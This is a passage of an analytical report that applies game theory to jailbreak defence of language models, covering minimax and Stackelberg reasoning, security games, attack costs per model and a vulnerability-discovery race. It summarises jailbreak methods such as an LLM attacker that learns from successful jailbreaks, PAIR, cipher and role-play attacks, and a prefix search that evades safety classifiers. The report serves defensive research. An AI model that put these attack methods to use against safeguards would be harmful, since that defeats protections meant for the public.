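As an alternative, Rios Insua and colleagues propose adversarial risk analysis, a Bayesian method. The defender describes its uncertainty about the attacker's aims and abilities with probabilities, works out what each possible attacker would do, and chooses the defence with the best expected result. In the toy case above, suppose the learner thinks there is a 75% chance that the spammer has the stated costs and a 25% chance that the spammer will change nothing. Its expected cost is then

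$$0.75\left(-w + \tfrac{3}{2}w^2\right) + 0.25\left(-w + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2\right) = -w + \tfrac{5}{4}w^2$$

The best weight is 0.4, between the leader's one third and the 1 that would be right for a passive spammer.

This removes the need to know the costs exactly, but the learner must choose the probabilities, and poor choices can lead to a poor filter. The attacker may also reason about the defender's beliefs. Modelling those beliefs, and the attacker's beliefs about them, can lead to an infinite series of decision problems. Brückner also considered a Bayesian version but left it for future work.

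### Several filters and one attacker

Spammers rarely write for a single filter. Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, studied a game in which several learners each fit a linear model at the same time. The attacker sees all the models and then chooses one alteration of the data to use against every learner. The attacker's best response again has an exact formula. With a single feature $x$, model weights $\theta_i$, a target prediction $z$ and a price $\lambda$ for changes, it is

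$$x' = \frac{\lambda x + z\sum_i \theta_i}{\lambda + \sum_i \theta_i^2}$$

Suppose $x$ and $\lambda$ are 1, the attacker wants every prediction to be 0, and every learner uses a weight of 1. The attacker lowers the feature to 1/2 against one learner and to 1/5 against four, because the same change then moves four predictions toward 0 instead of one.

Tong and colleagues substitute this response into each learner's cost, which removes the attacker as a separate player and leaves a simultaneous game among the learners. They prove that the equilibria of the original game are exactly the Nash equilibria of this smaller game, combined with the attacker's best response. The learners still move before the attacker, and are simultaneous only with one another. The exact costs are too complicated to work with, so Tong and colleagues replace them with upper bounds. The resulting game has a single equilibrium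 in which all learners choose the same model, and convex optimisation can find it.

AI developers are in a similar position when attackers try one jailbreak template on many companies' models. Each developer's choice affects which template is worth writing, and so which attacks the others face.

### From word lists to prompts

*Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of an adversarial game to language models. It cites Brückner and Scheffer for a game in which an attacker adds noise to maximise the classifier's loss. This worst case is only one of the three versions of their 2011 model, and it performed worst against later spam.

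The attacker in their system is a language model that rewrites whole prompts. It compares a failed jailbreak with a similar one that succeeded, writes down why the second worked, and uses that lesson to revise the failed prompt, making up to three attempts. The defender studies the successful attacks and writes safety instructions for the protected model. After ten rounds, these instructions lowered the attack success rate by an average of 7.99% compared with the best earlier defence, across four models and ten kinds of attack that had not appeared in training.

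The definitions of the two games and the choice between zero-sum and general-sum costs apply to prompts unchanged, but the formulas don't. In the spam model, the cost of a change is the squared distance between two lists of features, and the filter's score is linear in those features, so the best attack has a simple formula. Prompts have no comparable measure of distance. Two prompts can mean the same thing with hardly a word in common, and deleting "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning. A language model's reply is also far from linear in its input, so an attacker has to search for good prompts and usually can't tell whether a better one exists.

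Even for e-mail, the spam model was a simplification. A word is either present or absent, but the generator in the Stackelberg game can choose any value in between. The model also does not require an altered message to make sense. With $\rho_G$ at 4, the generator added about 15 words to each spam message and removed about 18, whether or not the result still advertised anything. A jailbreak is useful only if its harmful request stays intact, so Zhou and colleagues have their attacker preserve the core message of the prompt it rewrites.

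Without convex costs, the uniqueness theorem does not apply, and a method that solves the leader's problem exactly for a spam filter gives only an approximate solution. Rios Insua and colleagues mention gradient methods from 2019 that approximate solutions in more general games. Brückner's difficulty with new spam campaigns is probably worse for prompts, because an attacker can invent a role-play or a code unlike anything in the training data.

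## When do both models choose the same defender?

On archived spam, the Nash filter and the best Stackelberg filter performed almost equally well. In some games, both models choose exactly the same defender, so the developer can choose one without knowing whether attackers will observe it. John von Neumann proved the best-known result of this kind, the minimax theorem, in 1928.

### The minimax theorem

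Take a zero-sum game in which each player has a finite number of pure strategies and may mix them freely. Let $M$ be the table of the attacker's payoffs, with one row for each defender strategy and one column for each attack. If the defender mixes with probabilities $x$ and the attacker with probabilities $y$, the attacker earns $u(x, y) = x^\top M y$ on average and the defender loses the same amount. According to the theorem, it makes no difference who commits first:

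$$\min_x \max_y \; u(x, y) \;=\; \max_y \min_x \; u(x, y)$$

On the left side of the equation, the defender commits first and the attacker responds, and on the right, the attacker commits first. Both sides equal the value of the game, $v$. *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026), a quantum computing paper that uses security games, also gives Maurice Sion's extension of the minimax theorem.

Sion's version of the minimax theorem allows infinitely many strategies if each player chooses from a compact convex set and the payoff is quasi-convex in the minimiser's choice and quasi-concave in the maximiser's. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.

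A minimax defender solves the left-hand problem by definition. So does a Stackelberg defender, because an attacker who best-responds to $x$ earns $\max_y u(x, y)$ and the defender loses exactly that. The argument for a Nash equilibrium $(x', y')$ takes three steps:

1. The attacker cannot gain by switching, so its payoff is the most that anyone can earn against $x'$. This is at least $v$, because no defender can hold the attacker below $v$.
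2. The defender cannot gain by switching either, so the same payoff is the least that any defender concedes to $y'$. This is at most $v$, because no attacker can guarantee more than $v$.
3. The payoff is therefore $v$, and $x'$ holds every attacker to $v$ or less, which makes it a minimax defender.

Conversely, take any minimax defender and any attacker policy that guarantees $v$. The defender keeps the payoff at or below $v$ and the attacker keeps it at or above $v$, so neither can gain by switching and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. As Conitzer notes, optimal commitment then neither helps nor hurts. If the two sides of the equation differ, as they can when players may not mix, steps 1 and 2 contradict each other and the game has no Nash equilibrium.

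### Blocking one of two attack families

Suppose jailbreaks come in two families, role-play and ciphers (encoded requests). The defender can block only one family, and the attacker can use only one. The table shows the attacker's payoff, which is also the defender's loss.

| | Attacker uses role-play | Attacker uses ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Defender blocks role-play | 0 | 1 |
| Defender blocks ciphers | 1 | 0 |

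If neither side randomizes, an attacker who sees which family the defender blocks uses the other one and succeeds with probability 1. If the attacker had to commit to a family first, the defender would block it, and the probability of success would be 0.

If the defender blocks role-play with probability $p$ and ciphers otherwise, role-play succeeds with probability $1-p$ and ciphers with probability $p$. An attacker who knows $p$ therefore succeeds with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. The defender does best at $p = 1/2$, where the attacker succeeds half the time. An attacker who commits first also does best by choosing each attack with probability $1/2$, and again succeeds half the time.

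A similar pattern holds in the game between an image classifier and an attacker who slightly alters its inputs to fool it. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) shows that this game has no equilibrium if both sides are deterministic, and that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one has a lower worst-case risk. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that once both sides randomise, the game has the same value whichever side moves first.

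The defender must also be able to randomize over enough strategies. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2024) finds that the minimax theorem fails when the leader can randomize over only a limited number. For example, if a defender blocks one of three attack families at a time and can randomize between blocking only two of them, an attacker who observes this strategy always succeeds by using the third. An attacker who instead commits first to an even mix of all three succeeds only two thirds of the time.

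These success rates are for a single attempt. If the defender in the two-family game draws again for every prompt, an attacker who sends five prompts gets through at least once with probability $1 - 1/2^5$, or about 97%. If the defender draws once and keeps the result, an attacker who tries both families is certain to succeed by the second attempt.

Language models already sample their replies at random, but sampling varies only the reply to a given prompt, with probabilities set by training. It does not change the weights or which attack families safety training covered. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt under 20 sampling settings. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed at least once on 18–28% of prompts. A single model could reproduce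 the half-and-half defender by refusing each family half the time, but its developer would have to train it to do so.

### Why neural networks fall outside the theorem

A developer chooses a network's weights rather than a probability for every possible policy. The set of allowed weights can be convex, for example if each weight can take any value between two limits. But Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, identify two obstacles. The payoff is generally not convex or concave in the weights, and the average of two networks' outputs may be a function that no single network of the same size can produce.

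Suppose a defender has one weight, $\theta$, between 0 and 1, and blocks role-play attacks with probability $\theta^2$ and cipher attacks with probability $(1-\theta)^2$. It blocks every role-play attack at $\theta = 1$ and every cipher attack at $\theta = 0$. Choosing between these two settings with equal probability would block each family half the time. No single $\theta$ can do this, and $\theta = 1/2$ blocks each family only a quarter of the time.

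If this defender commits first, its best choice is $\theta = 1/2$, and the attacker succeeds three quarters of the time. If the attacker commits first, it mixes the families evenly, the defender responds with $\theta = 0$ or $\theta = 1$, and the attacker succeeds half the time. The order matters even though the weight comes from a convex set. If the developer could choose at random between the two end models, the attacker's success rate would be one half in either order.

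*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives a starker example, in which one player chooses $x$ to minimise $\sin(x+y)$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. Whoever moves second can set $x+y$ to any angle, so $\sin(x+y)$ is 1 if the minimiser moves first and −1 if the maximiser does. If both players may choose their angles at random, each can pick uniformly from the full circle, and the average is 0 whoever moves first.

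Randomising over weights restores equality more generally, as long as the payoff is continuous and the weight sets are compact, but it may require a very large collection of models. Jin and colleagues prove that an even mix of $N$ fixed models is close to optimal if $N$ is large enough. The $N$ their proof requires grows at least in proportion to the opponent's parameter count, so the bound is of no practical use against an attacker with billions of parameters.

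Gidel and colleagues are more optimistic about single networks because a wide network can contain several smaller ones and average their outputs. A single pair of large networks can therefore reach an approximate equilibrium in which neither loses much to any smaller network. This result assumes that the payoff is linear in what each network represents. The assumption holds for the average score in a zero-sum jailbreak game, which is linear in the attacker's prompt probabilities and in the defender's reply probabilities.

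However, their proof covers simple fully connected networks, not language models. The guarantee also covers only smaller opponents, and real attackers may not be small. The size of the opponents it covers grows with roughly the square root of the size of the large networks, so making the networks four times as large only doubles the size of those opponents.

### Local minimax points

Finding the best commitment is NP-hard in general when the payoff is neither convex nor concave, so training usually searches for a local solution. In a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain from a small change while the other stays still. Jin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test for a player who commits first, and propose the local minimax point instead. With the defender choosing $x$ to minimise $f$ and the attacker choosing $y$ to maximise it, $(x^*, y^*)$ is a local minimax point if,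 for every small enough $\delta$,

$$f(x^*, y) \;\le\; f(x^*, y^*) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert y' - y^*\rVert \le h(\delta)} f(x, y')$$

for all $x$ and $y$ within $\delta$ of $x^*$ and $y^*$. The radius $h(\delta)$ must shrink to zero with $\delta$. The second inequality lets the attacker respond to the defender's change before comparing the results.

If the defender's loss is $f(x,y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$, the point $(0,0)$ is a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium. The loss there is 0. If the defender moves to $x = 0.1$ and the attacker stays at $y = 0$, the loss falls to −0.01, so the defender has a reason to move. But the attacker's best response to that move is $y = 0.25$, which raises the loss to 0.0525, so a defender who expects a response should stay at 0. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but the converse is false.

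Some games have no local minimax points, and even the best overall commitment may not be one. Jin and colleagues use $f(x,y) = 0.2xy - \cos y$, with $x$ between −1 and 1 and $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. The defender's best commitment is $x = 0$, against which the attacker does equally well with $y = \pi$ and $y = -\pi$. The defender would gain by lowering $x$ if the attacker always played $\pi$, or by raising $x$ if the attacker always played $-\pi$, but either change would make the attacker switch. Similarly, the half-and-half defender would do better against role-play alone by blocking role-play more often, but the attacker would then switch.

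Jin and colleagues also studied gradient descent ascent, a method in which both players repeatedly adjust their weights in the direction that helps them. As the attacker's steps become much larger than the defender's, the points where training can settle are the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. This agrees with Zrnic and colleagues' argument that the slower player leads.

### Security games that are not zero-sum

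The two models can also agree when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. Korzhyk and colleagues proved this for security games, such as the airport patrols, in which the attacker hits a single target. If the attacker hits target $i$, having it covered always helps the defender, by an amount $\Delta D_i$, and hurts the attacker, by an amount $\Delta A_i$.

Their proof turns the game into a zero-sum one. If the attacker hits target $i$ with probability $a_i$, and the defender changes its coverage from $c_i$ to $c'_i$, the defender's payoff changes by

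$$\sum_i a_i\,(c'_i - c_i)\,\Delta D_i$$

Now replace the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's, so that $\Delta A_i$ takes the place of $\Delta D_i$, and adjust the attack probabilities to

$$\bar a_i = \lambda\, a_i\, \frac{\Delta D_i}{\Delta A_i}$$

where $\lambda$ makes them sum to 1. The change in the defender's payoff is then $\lambda$ times what it was, so the defender ranks all coverage plans as before. The attacker's payoffs have not changed, and it still hits the same targets with positive probability, so it is still playing a best response. Each equilibrium of the original game therefore corresponds to an equilibrium of the zero-sum game with the same defender. It follows that the Nash defenders of a security game are exactly its minimax defenders.

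In one of their examples, a single guard protects three targets. The attacker earns 1 from an uncovered target and 0 from a covered one, while the defender earns 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and 0 otherwise. The Nash defender covers each target one third of the time, even though it values the catches differently. The attacker chooses the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which give the defender the same expected payoff from guarding any of them.

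Nash equilibria of security games are also interchangeable, so a defender policy from one equilibrium and an attacker policy from another still form an equilibrium. This rules out the mismatch that worried Brückner and colleagues in the spam game. The defender's payoff can still vary with the attacker's choice of equilibrium policy, but the defender cannot improve it by switching policies.

For Stackelberg defenders, the result needs a further condition. A guard may follow a schedule that covers several targets, and the condition is that any subset of an allowed schedule is also allowed. Every Stackelberg defender is then a Nash defender. The proof supposes that a Stackelberg defender leaves the attacker with more than the minimax payoff, and constructs a better commitment:

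1. Start from a minimax defender. It covers each of the attacker's previously favourite targets more heavily than the Stackelberg defender did, since all of them now pay the attacker less.
2. Reduce the coverage of those targets slightly, until they are again just more attractive than all the others. The subset condition makes this possible, because a guard can drop one target from a schedule and keep the rest.
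3. The attacker again chooses among the same targets, but each has more coverage than under the original commitment. The defender is better off, so the original commitment was not optimal.

Airport checkpoints satisfy the condition because each covers a single target, but air marshals do not because they must fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game with one guard and two schedules, each covering a pair of targets. The Stackelberg defender divides its time equally between the pairs, which leads the attacker to choose a target that gives the defender a payoff of 9.5. The Nash defender always guards the first pair, and the attacker hits the other target in that pair, giving the defender a payoff of −2.

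Korzhyk and colleagues show that when a Stackelberg defender strategy is also a Nash defender strategy, it remains an equilibrium choice even if the defender is unsure whether the attacker can observe it.

### Several attacks at once

The equivalence can fail when the attacker hits more than one target, even if every schedule covers only one target. In the following game from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender has one guard, and each cell gives the defender's payoff first.

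| | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −10, 1 | −11, 3 |
| Target 2 | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| Target 3 | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |

With one attack, the defender's coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 in both models. With two attacks, the Stackelberg defender keeps this policy. The policy makes target 1 no more attractive than the others, so the attacker hits targets 2 and 3, and the defender loses 5 on average.

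The Nash defender never guards target 1 and guards each of the other two half the time. It takes the attacks as given, and guarding target 1 would save at most 1 point. At least one of the other targets is attacked with probability one half or more, so guarding that target saves at least 1.5 points on average. Because target 1 is unguarded, the attacker always hits it and divides its second attack between the other two, so the defender loses 12.5 points.

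To measure how often the two models differ, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. With one attack and single-target schedules, the Stackelberg defender was always a Nash defender, as the theorem requires. With one attack and larger schedules that broke the subset condition, the models generally differed in fewer than 6% of games, and the differences disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. With two or three attacks, they differed in many games across a wide range of settings. The payoffs were random integers, so these frequencies do not apply directly to real contests.

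Allowing several attacks also changes which model's defender is easier to compute. For a game given as a payoff table, Conitzer describes a fast method for finding the best commitment, but nobody knows a fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium. According to *Where to Hide the Traps*, in security games with several attacks, a Nash equilibrium can be found in polynomial time, while finding the best commitment is NP-hard.

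### Do jailbreak defences meet these conditions?

Security games assume that the defender has too few guards to protect every target, whereas the safety theorem in *MAGIC* assumes that a safe reply exists for every prompt. A jailbreak defender faces trade-offs like those in security games when protecting one topic weakens protection of another, or when it cannot tell harmful requests from legitimate ones.

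In the second case, blocking a topic also turns away legitimate users, whether or not anyone attacks it. The security game does not include this loss. With this loss added, the game no longer corresponds to a zero-sum game, because the loss does not depend on the attack probabilities.

The subset condition is also doubtful for training. If a schedule represents a training change and its targets are the topics that the change protects, the condition requires that the developer be able to remove protection from any one topic while keeping the rest. Separate filters for separate topics might allow this, but a change to shared weights may affect many topics together. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave unstable verdicts on 89% of copyright prompts and on none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Protection can therefore be uneven, but this result doesn't show that a developer can adjust it one topic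 at a time.

A developer who could weaken protection selectively might still be unable to commit to doing so. Korzhyk and colleagues raise a similar problem for air marshals. Marshals could fly one leg of a tour as ordinary passengers, but they would have to convince attackers that they would not intervene in a hijacking.

The assumption of a single attack fits jailbreaks worst, since an attacker can ask about many topics in one afternoon. The models can disagree even without the 10-point loss that the defender takes in the counterexample above when target 1 is covered. That loss may make the counterexample look unlike a jailbreak, because a refused request does a developer very little harm. Suppose instead that a blocked request is worth 0 to both sides, the defender can protect one topic at a time, and the attacker can try two.

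| Topic | Attacker's gain if unblocked | Defender's loss if unblocked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

The Stackelberg defender protects A 75% of the time and B 25%. Protecting B 25% of the time is just enough to make it no more attractive than C, so the attacker tries A and C, and the defender loses $0.25 \times 5 + 1 = 2.25$. The Nash defender protects A 90% of the time and B 10%. The attacker then always tries B and usually tries A, and the defender loses 4.2.

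If extra attempts carry no penalty, the attacker will try all three topics whatever the defender does. In both models, the defender then always protects A, because that prevents the largest loss. The models can therefore disagree only if the attacker can try several topics but not all of them, perhaps because the provider closes accounts after a few suspicious requests.

The models also agree if the defender's loss is the same multiple of the attacker's gain for every attack. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves that the Stackelberg and Nash payoffs are equal in this case, even for coordinated attacks on several targets. The table doesn't meet this condition, because the defender's loss is one sixth of the attacker's gain for A, equal to the gain for B and one third of the gain for C. The attacker only slightly prefers B to C, but the defender loses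 four times as much from B, so a little protection for B is enough to move the attacker to C.

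## When does committing first call for a different defender?

In a zero-sum game where both sides can randomize freely, moving first gives the defender no reason to change its policy. But few jailbreak contests are zero-sum, because each side can suffer losses that don't benefit the other. An attacker who spends a week on a failed jailbreak, for example, loses time that the developer doesn't gain. A developer who commits first can use the prospect of such losses to deter attacks.

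### What each side pays

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce forbidden output, regardless of the attacker's effort. A success after one query counts the same as a success that used every query allowed. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives less credit for successes that needed more queries. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures effort by computation instead of queries. In PAIR, a well-known attack, one language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies. The attacking model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a rewrite involving 1,000 tokens takes a 7-billion-parameter model about 14 trillion operations.

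Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques and tried 1,000 random combinations on leading models from four companies. In July 2026, the cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These estimates assume that the attacker already has the team's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as absolute costs. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which cost more to run but can be more effective against well-protected models.

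Expert time varies just as widely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that one took 40 times as much expert effort as the other to jailbreak for biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes improvements in safeguards mainly to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models.

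Attackers also risk losing their accounts. Suppose a jailbreak is worth 10 to an attacker and each attempt succeeds 10% of the time. After 60% of failures the provider closes the account, which costs the attacker 2. The expected payoff from an attempt is

$$0.1 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 2 = -0.08$$

The attacker is better off staying away, even though one attempt in ten would work. The developer earns nothing from closing an account and may lose a subscription fee.

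Over-refusal also hurts developers, but an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon gains nothing when the model refuses a legitimate user. For example, after Paulus and colleagues trained a Llama model against an attacker, its compliance with harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak may get past a refusal and still produce a useless answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss of quality. Instructions for a bomb are hard to grade, so they used questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, broke the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and compared the answers with those of the original model:

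$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The accuracy after the jailbreak includes only questions that the model did not refuse. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. PAIR imposed a tax of up to 91%, which would leave about 8% correct. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy very little. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced the quality of the answers. An attack that almost always gets an answer can therefore be worth less to the attacker than one that works half the time.

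The jailbreak tax may be shrinking. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of science questions. The average loss in performance was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such decrease between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

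The difference may come from the attacks. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, which stronger models decode better. Unlike PAIR, none needed a language model to rewrite the question. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

A strong attack does not necessarily reduce the quality of a model's answers by much. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically searches for a prefix that gets a request past the safety classifiers, evaded them on 92–100% of requests and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Still, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such losses when they argue that a model is safe.

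### Why a zero-sum attacker might aim for gibberish

Useless output also matters in training, because an attacker learns to produce whatever it is rewarded for. In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues' training method, the attacker rewrites a harmful or benign request and the defender replies. The defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones, for example by offering safe information on a related subject.

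Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker could win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. They expect training on such a game to end far from the equilibrium, with a defender that is not robust.

Their alternative swaps the criteria, so the attacker earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. The table uses illustrative scores for replies to a harmful request.

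| Defender's reply | Defender's reward | Zero-sum attacker's reward | Reward with swapped criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe related information | 9 | −9 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker does equally well by causing a real jailbreak or by making the defender output gibberish, and gibberish may be easier to get. With swapped criteria, only a real jailbreak benefits the attacker. A separate judge marks down prompts that no longer have the intent of the original request, so the attacker cannot win by asking for something else.

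The argument depends on how the judge scores gibberish. With the *MAGIC* reward, a judge that treated gibberish as a harmless reply to a harmful request would give the defender 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with −1.5 for harmful output. A zero-sum attacker would still gain more from a real jailbreak. Paulus and colleagues also do not report a run that changed only the attacker's reward to the zero-sum version, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of that change.

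Swapping the criteria changes which prompts the attacker sends, but not which reply to a given prompt is best. Commitment matters only if the defender gains from changing the attacker's behavior, and the largest such change is making the attacker give up.

### A race to find a vulnerability

Majumdar and Chavan study deterrence in their investment game. A system has a vulnerability that neither side has found. The defender would find and remove it at an average rate $m$, which it can raise by paying for automated tests or human red-teamers. The attacker chooses a search rate $x$. Both search times are random, with exponential distributions, so the attacker gets there first with probability

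$$\frac{x}{x+m}$$

If the attacker wins, it can use the vulnerability until the defender repairs it. Let $V$ be what this is worth to the attacker on average, and $c$ the price of each unit of search, which the attacker pays in advance. Its expected payoff is

$$V\,\frac{x}{x+m} - c\,x$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best response. With $M = V/c$, it is

$$x = \sqrt{Mm} - m \quad \text{if } m < M, \qquad x = 0 \quad \text{if } m \ge M$$

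So $M$ is the discovery rate that deters the attacker. Below it, the attacker succeeds with probability $1 - \sqrt{m/M}$.

Cheap attacks make deterrence hard. Suppose a search that would find a vulnerability once a month on average costs $58, the price for Grok 4.5, and a working jailbreak is worth $5,800 to the attacker. Then $M$ is 100 a month, and to deter the attacker the developer has to find the vulnerability in about seven hours on average. If the search costs $278, the price for Gemini, the developer has about 35 hours.

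The defender commits to $m$ first. It pays $k$ for each unit of discovery above a baseline rate $m_0$ that it already has, and loses $A$ on average if the attacker wins. It therefore minimises

$$k(m - m_0) + A\left(1 - \sqrt{m/M}\right)$$

for rates up to $M$. Majumdar and Chavan find three regimes when the baseline is too low to deter:

- If discovery is expensive, with $k \ge A/(2\sqrt{Mm_0})$, the defender buys nothing and accepts the risk.
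- At intermediate prices it raises the rate to $A^2/(4k^2M)$, and the attacker continues at lower odds.
- If $k \le A/(2M)$, it raises the rate to $M$ and attacks stop.

With $M = 4$, $A = 8$ and a baseline of 1, for example, the attacker initially succeeds half the time. The defender invests nothing if $k$ is 2 or more. At $k = 1.5$ it raises the rate to 1.78, which reduces the attacker's chance to one third. At $k = 1$ or less it raises the rate to 4 and deters the attack. A defender able to deter attacks may therefore still choose to accept some. Majumdar and Chavan credit Ebel and Mitra (2024) with distinguishing the investment that would discourage an attack from the investment worth making.

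Faster repair also helps because it shortens the time an attacker benefits from a successful attack, which lowers $V$ and $M$. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, deterrence costs 3.40 through discovery alone and 2.58 if the defender also invests in faster repair. When attacks cost less, deterrence is no longer worthwhile and the attacker succeeds 58% of the time under either plan, but investing in repair reduces the expected time that the system spends compromised from 0.58 to 0.25 units. These values are illustrative because Majumdar and Chavan did not fit the model to data on real attacks.

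### The same race without commitment

Majumdar and Chavan solve only the game in which the defender leads. The simultaneous version below is this report's own calculation from their payoffs, with the repair rate fixed and the baseline close to zero. Each side now takes the other's search rate as given:

1. The attacker's best response satisfies $(x+m)^2 = Mm$, as before.
2. The defender minimises $km + A\,x/(x+m)$ while $x$ stays fixed, which gives $(x+m)^2 = Ax/k$.
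3. Both conditions hold in equilibrium, so $Mm = Ax/k$. Writing $z = A/(kM)$, this means $x = m/z$.
4. Putting this value of $x$ into the first condition gives the defender's discovery rate, and the attacker then succeeds with probability $1/(1+z)$.

The two defenders are

$$m_{\text{simultaneous}} = M\left(\frac{z}{1+z}\right)^2, \qquad m_{\text{committed}} = \begin{cases} M z^2/4 & \text{if } z < 2 \\ M & \text{if } z \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

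The table sets $M$ and $k$ to 1, so $z$ equals $A$. The total cost is the defender's spending plus its expected loss.

| Loss $A$ | Defender | Discovery rate | Chance of compromise | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Committed | 0.0625 | 75% | 0.438 |
| 0.5 | Simultaneous | 0.111 | 67% | 0.444 |
| 1 | Either | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | Committed | 0.5625 | 25% | 0.938 |
| 1.5 | Simultaneous | 0.36 | 40% | 0.96 |
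| 4 | Committed | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 4 | Simultaneous | 0.64 | 20% | 1.44 |

With a loss of 4, the committed defender spends more on discovery than the simultaneous defender but has a lower total cost because it deters the attacks. The simultaneous defender never deters attacks, however large the loss. If attackers stayed away, discovery would have no benefit, so the defender would cut it. Attackers would expect that and return. As the loss grows, the simultaneous defender's total cost approaches $2kM$, while the committed defender's is $kM$, so committing reduces total cost by at most half.

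### Why a committed defender sometimes buys less

With a loss of 0.5, the committed defender chooses less discovery than the simultaneous one and tolerates more compromises, because a little extra discovery makes the attacker search harder. An attacker facing almost no competition can win with little effort, but needs more as the defender speeds up. The attacker's search rate, $\sqrt{Mm} - m$, rises until the defender's rate $m$ reaches $M/4$, then falls to zero at $m = M$.

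When $M$ is 1, raising discovery from 0.0625 to 0.111 raises the attacker's search rate from 0.188 to 0.222. The simultaneous defender treats that rate as fixed, so it overestimates the benefit of the extra discovery. When discovery is above $M/4$, the simultaneous defender underestimates the benefit. For example, raising discovery from 0.64 to 1 reduces the attacker's search rate from 0.16 to zero. When discovery is exactly $M/4$, changing it slightly has no effect on the attacker's search rate, so the two defenders make the same choice.

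This happens when $z$ is 1. Since $M = V/c$,

$$z = \frac{A}{V} \times \frac{c}{k}$$

The first factor compares the defender's loss with the attacker's gain, and the second compares the resources each side needs to search. If both factors are 1, commitment changes nothing. If the defender would lose three times what the attacker would gain and both sides need the same resources to search, $z$ is 3 and the committed defender deters the attack. A jailbreak that could lead to mass casualties probably has a high $z$, because the harm would far exceed what most attackers would gain from it. A jailbreak that only makes a model swear may have a $z$ well below 1.

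Another way to see the difference is to change the simultaneous defender's payoff so that it earns $A/M$ for every unit of the attacker's search. Its best responses stay the same, because it takes that search as given. But the game becomes equivalent to a zero-sum game, so the simultaneous defender is a minimax defender of the altered game. With $A = 4$ and $M = k = 1$, a defender who committed first in the altered game would have a cost of

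$$4 - 8\sqrt{m} + 5m$$

This is lowest at $m = 0.64$, the simultaneous defender's choice. A simultaneous defender therefore acts as if it benefited from the attacker's wasted effort, whereas a real developer doesn't benefit from that effort and would rather the attacker made none.

The evidence on safeguards does not show whether developers more closely resemble the defender who commits first or the one who moves simultaneously. Developers protect more strongly against biological misuse than against lesser harms, but this fits both models, since both defenders put more effort into discovery as the potential loss rises.

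### How much depends on the assumptions?

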